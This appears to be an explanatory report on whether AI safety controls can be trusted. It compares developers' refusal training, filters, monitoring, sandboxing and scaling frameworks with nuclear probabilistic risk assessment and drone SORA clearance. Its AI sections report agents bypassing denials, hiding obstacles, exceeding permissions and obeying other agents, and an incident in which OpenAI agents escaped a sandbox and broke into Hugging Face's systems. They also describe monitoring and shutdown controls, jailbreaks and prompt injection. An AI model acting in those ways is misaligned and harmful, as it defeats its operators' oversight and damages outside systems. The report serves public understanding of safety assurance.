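# Can AI safety controls be trusted when serious harm occurs? Lessons and limits of nuclear and drone safety assurance

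## What are AI safety controls, and what would it take to trust them?

AI safety controls, also called safeguards, are measures that prevent an artificial intelligence system from causing harm or limit the harm it causes. Some work inside the AI model, others in the software around it or in the organisation that runs it. Developers built most current controls for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many tasks their developers did not specify in advance.

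Engineers have to show that a safety control works as well as build it. They call this safety assurance, the work of producing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The nuclear and aviation industries have done this for decades, and AI developers have begun to borrow their methods. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI now ties every research job in which a model works as an agent (taking a series of actions with software tools) to an approved safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. It is still unclear whether such an argument can justify as much trust in a language model as in a reactor.

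### Basic terms

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm. For example, a pump in a workshop fills a steel tank with compressed air, and the tank's walls can hold the air up to a certain pressure. The hazard is pressure above that limit. The harm is the injury when the tank bursts and a piece of steel hits someone. A hazard can exist without causing harm, as when an overfilled tank sits for an hour in an empty building and hurts nobody.

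The usual safeguard is a relief valve, which a spring holds shut until the pressure reaches a set point. The valve then opens and lets air out. A failure mode is a specific way the tank or the valve can fail. Corrosion may jam the valve shut, someone may set the spring too tight, or the valve may be too small to let air out as fast as the pump forces it in. Each of these has its own remedy, so it helps to list them separately. Safety assurance is the work an engineer does to address the whole list. She calculates the strength of the walls, tests the valve on a bench, schedules the next inspection and writes down why these steps are enough, so that somebody else can check her reasoning.

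The same terms apply to a language model, though they fit less well. If a user wants help growing a dangerous pathogen, the harm would be an outbreak. The hazard exists before any outbreak, as soon as the model will give usable help to someone who intends to act on it. Training the model to refuse is a safeguard, and one of its failure modes is the jailbreak, a request worded so that the model answers what it would normally decline.

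Agents bring a different kind of failure mode. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (alignment meaning, roughly, that a model acts as its developers and users intend) describes tests for several of these. Agents may bypass an explicit denial, attack computers outside their task, hide from users the obstacles they met, exceed their permissions, or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. The most serious outcome of this kind of failure is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' authority and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. OpenAI often writes such tests after it has identified a failure mode in a model, whereas the engineer with the tank could list most of the failure modes before the tank was filled.

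### The controls in use

The innermost control is refusal training, in which developers reward a model for declining harmful requests and, increasingly, for ignoring prompt injections. These are instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or file for an agent to find. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* distinguishes this training from controls in the product around the model, such as limits on an agent's network access.

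A filter is a separate classifier that scores the user's request, the model's answer or both, and blocks whatever scores too high. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, but exempts some trusted users. This is one form of restricted access, since a vetted scientist can get answers that an anonymous user cannot. Anthropic also pays outsiders for jailbreaks they find and has its own testers attack the system, a practice known as red-teaming.

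Monitoring covers whatever gets past the filters and what agents do when no user is watching. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. Anything suspicious goes to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI estimates that this adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

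A sandbox, finally, is a closed computing environment in which an agent can run code without reaching anything outside.

Nearly all of these depend on the developer running the model on computers it controls. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, so the developer's only remaining control is the model's original training, which a capable user can undo with further training.

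OpenAI stacks its controls. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of November 18, the company describes four layers, which it summarises as model alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. It calls the arrangement defence in depth, a term from nuclear engineering for the use of several protective layers, so that one failure does not by itself cause harm. The weight on each layer shifts over three stages:

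- **Research.** OpenAI trains and tests models in sandboxes with no live internet access. It restricts their privileges, isolates them in virtual machines and cuts the whole computing cluster off from outside networks. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out.
- **Internal deployment.** Employees use the model for practical work. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that it may then reach more of the internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal infrastructure, and that OpenAI relies more on alignment, system-level protections and real-time monitoring.
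- **External deployment.** The model becomes available to people and organisations more broadly, including as an agent on their own computers.

A model must pass a safety review to move up a stage. OpenAI says that during research it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it relies more on containment. In deployment it loosens containment and relies more on alignment, at the same time as the model can reach more. This makes sense only if the evidence about alignment has improved enough in between, so much depends on the review. Containment is not a safe fallback either. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

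### Frameworks that tie safeguards to capabilities

Most large developers set out in a written framework how strong their controls must be. The developer names a dangerous capability, tests each new model for it, and commits to stronger safeguards once a model crosses a set threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' documents. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment. Nine set capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting deployment, and eight state conditions for halting development.

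OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development. For biology, in the wording that METR reproduces, a model is High if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. Researchers call such help uplift, meaning the increase in a person's ability to do something, in this case something harmful, that comes from using an AI model. A model is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle without a human. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

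The thresholds do affect OpenAI's decisions. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that on August 7, 2026, OpenAI paused internal work on a model called Astra until it met stricter security controls, because the model's cyberattack capability might be rated Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on September 1, the company's first at that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

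Anthropic's framework shows how much such commitments can change. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Many readers took this as a binding promise to pause if the safeguards fell behind. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that a footnote weakened the commitment by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors did not meet similar standards.

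Version 3.0, in force from February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that overall risk depends on every developer, and that if one paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic still commits on its own to the protections it already had, but stronger ones, such as security that would stop a state from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic replaced the pledge with a public roadmap of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and a Risk Report every three to six months. It has revised the policy four times since, reaching version 3.4 in July.

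Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but grew more positive about it, particularly because they think the roadmap and the Risk Reports help compensate for the lost pledge. On balance, they also prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company would not have kept. That seems a fair judgement of Anthropic's candour, but their other observations matter more to anyone who has to rely on the controls. Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact, and the reports are independently reviewed only in narrow circumstances. If a company publishes a report calling the risk unacceptable and deploys anyway, it will not provoke the reaction that breaking a pledge would have.

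OpenAI faces the same competitive problem. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) summarises a November 30 essay in which the company proposes shared standards. Developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold, so that more cautious developers would not fall behind. OpenAI thinks the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor the models.

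### Preventing harm and limiting it

A relief valve keeps a tank from bursting, and a concrete wall around it protects the workshop if the tank bursts anyway. A workshop with an excellent valve but no wall is safe only as long as the valve works.

People who discuss AI controls often conflate preventing harm with limiting it after prevention fails, so it helps to assess each control on both. Refusal training and filters, if they work at all, work by preventing harm. Once a user has a usable answer, the developer can close the account, but the user keeps the text. A sandbox mostly limits harm, by restricting how far an agent can get when it attempts something it should not.

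Monitoring is harder to classify, because an alert limits harm only if somebody acts on it in time. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's targets in August were to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and to pause the work if staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Since November, a system called Control Room has been able to cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to Raj. On those figures, almost all the delay, up to an hour, comes from noticing the problem and deciding whether to stop. Cutting off the output also does not recover data that an agent has already sent elsewhere.

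The second question tends to have the poorer answer where the stakes are highest. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five criteria for the risks the company tracks. One is that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that it leaves little time to respond or that no response can undo it. A framework built around such harms has to rely mainly on prevention.

### Safe for what, and how often?

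An inspector certifies a relief valve as safe only for a particular gas, pressure and flow, and the same valve may clog on a tank of syrup. Similarly, answering questions in a chat window and working with write access to a company's code are different uses of an AI model, and evidence that the model is safe in the first use is only weak evidence that it is safe in the second.

A claim that a safety control can be trusted should also specify the harm it is meant to prevent. A filter that catches questions about pathogens may be useless against cyberattacks, and the frameworks do not all cover the same dangers. In April 2025, OpenAI listed nuclear and radiological risks as subjects for research, outside the categories for which it keeps mature tests and ongoing safeguards. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed these risks from its policy in version 3.0 without giving a reason. Confidence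 in either company's work on biological risks therefore should not extend to nuclear misuse.

Trusting a control also requires deciding how often the harm may happen. Suppose, for illustration, that a filter misses one dangerous request in 10,000. If 1,000 such requests arrive in a year, it lets one through every ten years on average. If a million arrive, it lets through a hundred a year. A hundred misses might be tolerable if the worst result is a pirated film but not if it is a pandemic, so the miss rate alone cannot show whether the filter is good enough. OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize" includes no numerical limit on frequency, and neither does Anthropic's recommendation that developers argue that catastrophic harm will not become "significantly more likely". Without a number, two honest reviewers can look at the same test results and disagree about whether the control passed.

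Even with the use, the harm and the frequency settled, developers of general-purpose models mostly cannot argue for safety as the engineer with the tank does. She works from a known design, and her trade has learned from generations of burst boilers how tanks and valves fail. Nuclear and aviation engineers argue in much the same way, on a far larger scale. The mechanism by which a language model refuses a request, however, emerged from training and was not designed part by part. OpenAI says that it cannot test a model in every situation the model might meet, so it relies on proxies in more constrained settings. It treats how well those results carry over to unfamiliar situations as a central research question. In training guidelines published in September 2026, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes, the company calls safety cases an "aspirational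 north star". It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power is hard because of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". A list of failure modes compiled on one model may therefore be incomplete for its successor.

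## How do nuclear power plants show that they are safe?

A nuclear reactor boils water by splitting uranium atoms, and the steam drives a turbine. Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel produces heat long afterwards because the radioactive fragments of the split atoms keep decaying. The fuel can melt within hours and release radioactive material if cooling water stops reaching it. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report from an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), lists three functions that a plant must keep up: controlling the power, cooling the fuel and confining the radioactive material.

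Engineers use two kinds of analysis to show that a plant is safe. Deterministic analysis shows that the plant can cope with each accident on a fixed list. Probabilistic analysis estimates how often accidents are likely to happen, including those in which several safeguards fail. Deterministic analysis is older. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American plants, nobody had a method for calculating a reactor's overall risk until 1975. Before then, regulators had to decide whether a plant posed "undue risk" without putting a number on the risk they were accepting.

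### Designing against a list of accidents

The design basis is the set of events that a plant must withstand. It typically includes a break in a main cooling pipe, the accidental withdrawal of a control rod (a rod that absorbs neutrons and so slows the reaction), an earthquake of a certain strength and a flood of a certain height. The list can be fairly short because each entry represents a group of similar accidents. Engineers choose the most demanding accident in each group, reasoning that a plant that survives the largest pipe break will also survive smaller ones. The Three Mile Island accident later showed that this reasoning can fail.

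For each entry, the engineers calculate what would happen, using pessimistic values for anything they are unsure of. They also apply the single-failure criterion, which requires the safety systems to work even if any one of their components fails during the accident. For example, if one pump is enough to cool the reactor, the plant needs at least two.

A backup pump is of little use if the same fire can destroy both it and the main pump. The IAEA group therefore recommends physical separation to protect against shared hazards such as fire and flooding, and diversity (equipment that does the same job in different ways) to protect against shared mistakes in design or maintenance. For a few failures, such as the sudden rupture of the steel vessel around the reactor core, engineers cannot provide independent backups, so they rely on careful choice of materials, regular inspection and extra strength.

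Engineers also simplify what they have to prove. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how nuclear plants use a protection envelope, a set of limits on pressure, temperature, coolant flow and neutron levels. A protection system can enforce these limits without sensing in detail what happens inside the core. Engineers then need strong evidence that this fairly simple system works, and can accept weaker evidence about the complicated reactor it protects.

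Four physical barriers usually separate the radioactive material from the public in a water-cooled reactor. They are the solid fuel itself, the metal tubes around it, the steel vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water, and the containment, a sealed structure around the whole system. Barriers do not protect themselves, however, so the industry surrounds them with five levels of defence in depth:

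| Level | Purpose | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, high-quality construction and operation |
| 2 | Detect failures and control abnormal operation | Automatic controls, limits and inspection |
| 3 | Control accidents within the design basis | Emergency cooling and other safety systems, accident procedures |
| 4 | Control more severe accidents and limit their effects | Extra equipment and trained crews, with priority for protecting the containment |
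| 5 | Reduce the harm from a large release of radioactive material | Off-site emergency response |

Each level exists in case the earlier ones fail, so the fifth is for when the first four have failed. The IAEA group expected the first four to work but still thought that dropping off-site plans would be inconsistent with defence in depth. It also warned that plants must not use accident management to excuse poor design at earlier levels, and that having several levels does not justify running a plant while one is missing. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses these five levels.

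This scheme puts prevention first because a plant becomes less predictable as it moves away from normal operation. Measures that keep it operating normally therefore tend to work better than measures that deal with the consequences. The group nevertheless stated that nobody can guarantee that an accident will stay within the design basis. For example, a plant designed for too low a flood level can satisfy every deterministic rule and still flood.

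### Calculating how often accidents happen

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which many countries call probabilistic safety assessment, identifies what can go wrong and estimates how likely it is and what the consequences would be. The first comprehensive PRA of a nuclear plant was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also known as WASH-1400, according to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a guide by NRC staff (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016).

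A PRA begins with an initiating event, something that disturbs normal operation, such as a broken pipe or a loss of grid power. A plant needs electricity to run many of its cooling systems even when it isn't generating any, so it keeps diesel generators for emergencies. Suppose a plant loses grid power 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years, and each of its two generators fails on demand with probability 0.02. Either generator alone can power the safety systems.

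An analyst draws the possible outcomes as an event tree, which starts from the loss of grid power and branches wherever a safeguard either works or fails. At the first branch, generator A starts in 98 cases out of 100 and the plant has power. In the other two, everything depends on generator B. If the failures are independent, the analyst can multiply along the branch on which both fail:

0.03 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ a year

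That is about once in 83,000 years for one plant. The numbers are illustrative, but the first is realistic. The *Loss of Offsite Power 2009 Update* (2011) put the rate for operating US reactors at 0.028 a year.

The 0.02 comes from a fault tree, which traces a failure back to its possible causes. Generator A is unavailable if it is out for maintenance, fails to start, or starts and then stops. An analyst might give these causes probabilities of 0.005, 0.005 and 0.01. Because any one cause is enough, she adds the probabilities to get 0.02, which is a good approximation when they are small. Each cause has causes of its own, such as a flat starter battery or a closed fuel valve, and the analyst continues until she reaches parts with known failure rates.

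Losing all power does not immediately damage the core, because batteries and steam-driven pumps can keep water moving for some hours. The crew may restore power in that time. If they fail in one case in ten, this sequence damages the core 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ times a year. The analyst repeats the calculation for thousands of sequences and adds up the results. The total is the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year) that seriously damage the fuel.

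Nobody could run a plant for 83,000 years to check the figure for total loss of power, but engineers can measure a failure rate of 0.02 in a few hundred test starts. PRA uses measurable rates like this to calculate the frequency of events too rare to observe. The IAEA group makes the more general point that if a plant has several independent levels of defence, each needs only moderate reliability, which engineers can measure from experience. The calculation relies on failures being independent, and a shared cause such as contaminated diesel fuel can make the true frequency far higher.

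### The numbers regulators ask for

The NRC adopted safety goals in 1986. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the cancer risk from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. The NRC also proposed a guideline that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years.

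Deaths near a plant are hard to calculate because they depend on the wind, the evacuation and other factors. NRC staff therefore proposed a simpler intermediate target: a core damage frequency of 1 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, or one event in 10,000 reactor-years (NRC, 1997). If the total loss of power in the diesel example always led to core damage, its frequency would be 12% of that target.

The reasons for setting separate targets for core damage and large releases are useful to anyone who has to judge a very small probability. According to the NRC history, the commission's advisory committee thought in 1980 that nobody could show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than one in 10,000 reactor-years, given the possibility of sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures. It therefore wanted a separate limit on how often a core melt led to a large release. In 1987, it suggested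 that the containment should prevent a large release in more than nine out of ten core melts. A plant would then need a good containment no matter how low its calculated risk of a core melt.

The NRC treats the goals as only one consideration in licensing a plant, alongside its ordinary regulations, which still require defence in depth and safety margins. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Use and Development of Probabilistic Safety Assessments at Nuclear Facilities* (2019) similarly calls probabilistic assessment a necessary complement to deterministic analysis.

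Probabilistic risk assessment has been useful mainly for finding weaknesses. The 1975 study showed, against the prevailing view, that a small break in a cooling pipe could contribute more to the risk than the large break plants were designed to withstand, because small breaks are more common. It also drew attention to human error and to single causes that disable several backups. Later studies found that losing all power was a major risk, and in 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to require plants to be able to keep their cores cool without power for a set time.

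### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed. They believed the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling that would have saved the core, and about half of the fuel melted.

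Before the Three Mile Island accident, the regulators' deterministic analysis had concentrated on large pipe breaks and had not dealt properly with a small leak that the crew misunderstood. The 1975 probabilistic risk assessment had pointed to both small leaks and human error, so the accident was partly a success for probabilistic analysis, although few people had acted on it. The containment also worked. Estimates compiled by Siu and colleagues put the release of radioactive iodine at 0.55 terabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity), less than a millionth of Chernobyl's. Plants afterwards rewrote their emergency instructions and installed control-room simulators that matched their own reactors.

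The reactor in the 1986 Chernobyl accident in Soviet Ukraine could become unstable at low power. As its cooling water boiled away, the chain reaction sped up, which boiled away more water. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) cites an account in which an accident at a small experimental reactor in Idaho had already led to a design rule against this kind of feedback. The Chernobyl crew was testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. To complete the test, the operators ran the reactor in its unstable range with several protections switched off.

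The power surged and destroyed the reactor within seconds. The reactor had no containment like the one that held at Three Mile Island, and nobody had time to manage the accident. An analysis that assumes operators will stay within the plant's limits leaves out this kind of failure. The IAEA group blamed inadequate defence in depth and pointed to the need for an effective regulator and a safety culture. The group also lists software reliability, some kinds of human error, and the influence of organisation and safety culture as hard to measure with PRA.

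At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, an earthquake cut off the grid and the diesel generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami more than twice as high as the plant was designed to withstand flooded most of the generators and much of the equipment that distributed their power. Three reactors melted down. The probability of generators failing independently was irrelevant because the same wave flooded them.

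Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, judged that the plant's engineered systems had held up remarkably well far beyond their design basis, but that the single-failure criterion was inadequate against a cause that overwhelmed everything at once. International rules have since changed. Training material on the IAEA's *SSR 2/1 (Rev. 1)* (2025), the agency's standard for plant design, emphasises that levels of defence should be independent and that designers should consider several reactors on one site together. Equipment that forms the last protection against a large release must now have some margin against hazards worse than the design basis, to avoid "cliff edge" effects, in which a slightly higher wave, for example, would wreck an otherwise safe plant.

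After Fukushima, critics complained that probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) had not predicted the accident. Siu and colleagues reply that a PRA does not make predictions, and that leaving out a scenario does not mean its analysts thought it impossible. They may have considered it unimportant for the decision at hand, or nobody may have known about it. This is a reasonable defence of PRA as a way of looking for weaknesses, but a weaker defence of the core damage frequency it calculates, because that figure covers only the accidents its analysts included.

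### Predicted and observed frequencies

The obvious way to check probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) is to count accidents. After Fukushima, researchers estimated accident rates by dividing the number of serious accidents by the years that reactors had operated. The estimates collected by Siu and colleagues range from about 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year. The estimates from the PRAs of 61 American reactors, mostly from 2008 or later, range from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁴, with a median of about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

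One of the collected estimates is based on six core damage accidents in 15,400 reactor-years worldwide, three of them at Fukushima. A rough calculation gives about 0.8 expected accidents over the same number of reactor-years if every reactor had matched the American median. Even if Fukushima is counted as one accident, there were four.

The NRC staff point out that the comparison is not quite fair, because it treats all reactors as interchangeable. Chernobyl's design differed greatly from American ones, and operators have improved their plants since the earlier accidents. American experience alone is much weaker evidence against the PRA estimates. One core damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years suggests a frequency of about 3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, but with so little data the 90% range is 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 8 × 10⁻⁴, which includes the PRA median. Accident counts therefore give good reason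 to doubt that the world's reactors have been as safe as American PRAs suggest American reactors are now, but they cannot show that the American figures are wrong.

The gap is wider when researchers measure accidents by their cost. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compared PRA simulations with a database of 99 nuclear events and concluded that PRA understates the frequency of accidents costing over a billion dollars by a factor of about 100. According to Wheatley and colleagues, specialists respond that most PRAs cover only some risks, often just faults that begin inside the plant during normal operation. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a longtime critic of the industry's safety record, similarly complained that risk assessments considered damage to the reactor core but left out the used fuel in the plant's storage pools. The specialists'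 response may be a fair defence of the method, but anyone who treats a partial estimate as the total risk will still underestimate it.

Wheatley and colleagues also analysed 174 accidents across the nuclear industry. The rate of costly accidents per reactor fell from the 1970s and roughly levelled off after Chernobyl. After Three Mile Island, the median cost of an accident fell by a factor of about 3.5, but the most expensive accidents made up a much larger share of the total cost. Fukushima alone accounted for nearly 60% of all the damage since 1946. The researchers ask whether better safety measures suppress small accidents but lead to rarer, larger ones. They also acknowledge that part of the change may have occurred because plants began to report more of their small accidents.

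The two camps now agree more about what PRA is good for. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (2018), Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, including an engineer from a Swiss plant, say they think PRA is weakest at estimating absolute overall risk and recommend adding statistics from real events. The NRC staff agree that a large gap between calculated and observed frequencies should prompt analysts to re-examine their models. They also note that PRA is more dependable for comparing the same plant before and after a change, because many errors affect both figures equally. Their published ranges for core damage frequency often span a factor of ten or more, and usually leave out the uncertainty from scenarios missing from the analysis.

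### Are such accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a more pessimistic explanation in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, which grew out of work on Three Mile Island. He argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in the long run in technologies with two properties. Their parts interact in ways that no designer or operator fully foresees, and they are tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to step in. Adding safeguards may not help, since every new device can itself fail or mislead someone. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from aircraft, where engineers who install a fire suppression system must then consider the new hazards that arise if it fails.

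High reliability theory began in the 1980s, when Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant. These organisations ran dangerous operations with few serious accidents, which seemed to contradict Perrow. The researchers attributed this to leaders who put safety first, constant training, staff who could act without waiting for permission, and backups for people as well as equipment. Such organisations also try hard to find small errors before they grow into large ones.

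The two theories disagree about how well organisations can learn from near misses. If most disasters give some warning, an organisation that studies its near misses can act before they happen. Perrow doubted this, because the next accident may combine familiar parts in a new way, and because people who fear blame have reasons to hide or reinterpret their mistakes. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the handling of American nuclear weapons. He had expected the good safety record to favour high reliability theory, but he found so many close calls that his conclusion was closer to Perrow's.

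The reactor accidents do not clearly support either theory over the other. Three Mile Island fits Perrow's theory well, since a stuck valve, a misleading light and a sensible-looking decision combined to melt a core. Fukushima fits it less well, because water flooding a generator is a simple failure, and a higher wall or a generator on a hill would have helped. The accident rate fell, which is evidence that the industry learned. But the rate then levelled off, and the worst accidents account for a growing share of the damage, which suggests that this learning has limits. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the two theories as complementary, which seems right for an engineer who has to plan for both.

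### What the method depends on

Nuclear safety analysis depends first on known physics. Engineers can calculate how quickly fuel heats up without water and how much pressure a containment will hold. The physics of severe accidents was less certain, and still is in places, but a reactor can release its radioactive material in only a limited number of ways, because the material has to get through the barriers around it.

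Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) also needs a plant design that stays much the same. A generator's failure rate over the past ten years is useful because the plant will probably run the same or a similar generator next year. When owners alter a plant, analysts update the PRA, and the estimated core damage frequency can change significantly. Conditions outside the plant can change too. Idaho National Laboratory's *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events* (2024) found that weather caused 33% of grid-power losses at American nuclear plants in 2009–2023, up from 16% in the preceding 22 years.

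Operating experience supplies the failure rates and tests the assumptions behind them. The NRC reviews events at American plants for accident precursors, including any fault that raises the probability of core damage by at least one in a million. These reviews let regulators learn which combinations of failures can occur before one causes a meltdown. In 1993, for example, a diesel generator and a steam-driven pump failed at the same time while another generator was out for maintenance.

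Finally, someone outside the company must be able to refuse approval. In the United States, an applicant for a new reactor design must submit a description of its probabilistic risk assessment and the results, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can refuse the licence if it finds the safety argument inadequate. Özcan compared nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines in *Establishing AI risk thresholds* and found that government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk, developers have to show that they meet it, and inspectors return to check. AI developers, by contrast, mostly govern themselves. Anthropic could withdraw its pledge to pause without asking anyone's permission, but the owner of a nuclear plant cannot drop a licence condition in the same way.

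## How are drones cleared to fly?

Aviation authorities assess the flight as well as the aircraft. An operator may need little more than a signed declaration to fly a drone over an empty field, but extensive engineering evidence to fly the same drone over a city. Authorities take this approach because small drones come in many models, which manufacturers soon replace, and most pose too little danger to justify the years regulators can spend examining a reactor that will run for decades.

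JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, wrote the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a widely used method for deciding how much evidence a flight needs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted version 2.5, JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024), in its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). SORA applies to flights that are too risky for the EU's lightly regulated "open" category but do not need the full "certified" treatment, which covers, for example, drones that carry people.

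SORA's target is fewer than one death per million flight hours among people on the ground who are not involved in the flight. JARUS chose this figure so that drones would pose no greater risk to bystanders than manned aircraft do. The targets for collisions with manned aircraft are fewer than one per 10 million flight hours where pilots mostly keep themselves apart, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic control separates them.

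### A worked example

The risk to people on the ground depends on how often the drone goes out of control, how many people are below and how large an area a crash would make lethal. EASA calls that area the critical area, meaning the ground where a standing person would be expected to be hit.

Suppose, for illustration, that a drone goes out of control 10⁻⁴ times an hour, or once in 10,000 hours. It flies over a suburb with 1,000 people per square kilometre, which is 0.001 people per square metre, and a crash is lethal within 10 square metres. The expected number of deaths is:

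10⁻⁴ × 0.001 × 10 = 10⁻⁶ per flight hour

This is exactly one death per million hours, so the flight just misses the target. The operator can improve the result by changing any of the three numbers:

| Illustrative flight | Losses of control per hour | People per km² | Average lethal area | Expected deaths per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suburb | 10⁻⁴ | 1,000 | 10 m² | 10⁻⁶ |
| Farmland | 10⁻⁴ | 100 | 10 m² | 10⁻⁷ |
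| Suburb, parachute always opens | 10⁻⁴ | 1,000 | 1 m² | 10⁻⁷ |
| Suburb, parachute opens 9 times in 10 | 10⁻⁴ | 1,000 | 1.9 m² | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| City | 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 | 10 m² | 10⁻⁵ |
| City, more reliable drone | 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 | 10 m² | 10⁻⁶ |

Moving the flight to farmland cuts the risk by a factor of ten without any change to the drone. The parachute cuts the risk as much only if it always opens. If it fails one time in ten, those failures cause more than half of the remaining risk. As with the diesel generators, the calculation assumes that failures are independent, but a dead battery could both stop the motors and disable the parachute.

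### From a flight plan to an assurance level

SORA replaces most of this arithmetic with tables, since few operators know how often their drone goes out of control. In the first of its ten steps, the operator describes the flight, the aircraft, the crew, the procedures for when something goes wrong, and a set of nested zones. In normal operation, the drone stays within the flight geography. If it leaves, it enters the contingency volume, where the crew can still bring it back or land it safely. The ground risk buffer surrounds both and leaves room for an out-of-control drone to come down.

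SORA counts any situation whose outcome "highly relies on providence" as loss of control. This includes a drone with a dead motor, so the term is broader in SORA than it is for AI systems.

The operator then looks up the ground risk class, from 1 to 10, in a table, using the drone's size, its top speed and the highest population density under the flight, including the buffer. In most of the table, a tenfold increase in population density raises the class by one. A delivery drone up to a metre across, with a top speed of 25 metres per second, is in class 5 over the suburb in the example.

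Mitigations can lower the class by one point for each cut in risk of roughly 90%. The operator can claim points if buildings shelter most of the people below, if the drone flies when fewer people are around, or if a parachute softens the impact. If the final class is above 7, the flight is outside SORA's scope.

The next three steps deal with collisions. An air risk class from a to d describes how often the drone is likely to meet manned aircraft. The operator can lower the class, for example by flying at quieter times or keeping the drone in sight. The operator must also have a way to detect and avoid any remaining traffic.

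In the seventh step, the two classes determine the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), from I to VI. A higher level requires more confidence that the flight will stay under control. For the delivery drone, the tables give:

| Flight | Ground risk class | Air risk class | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suburb, 1,000 people per km² | 5 | b | IV |
| Same suburb, with a parachute worth one point | 4 | b | III |
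| Fields, 30 people per km² | 3 | b | II |
| Same fields, with more air traffic | 3 | c | IV |

The last row shows that an operator cannot offset a high risk in the air with a low risk on the ground.

### Containment and evidence

An assessment of the planned route doesn't cover the town next to it, so the eighth step is to assess where a runaway drone might go. The area to check extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 kilometres and a maximum of 35. SORA uses the average population density of this area because nobody knows which way a runaway drone will fly.

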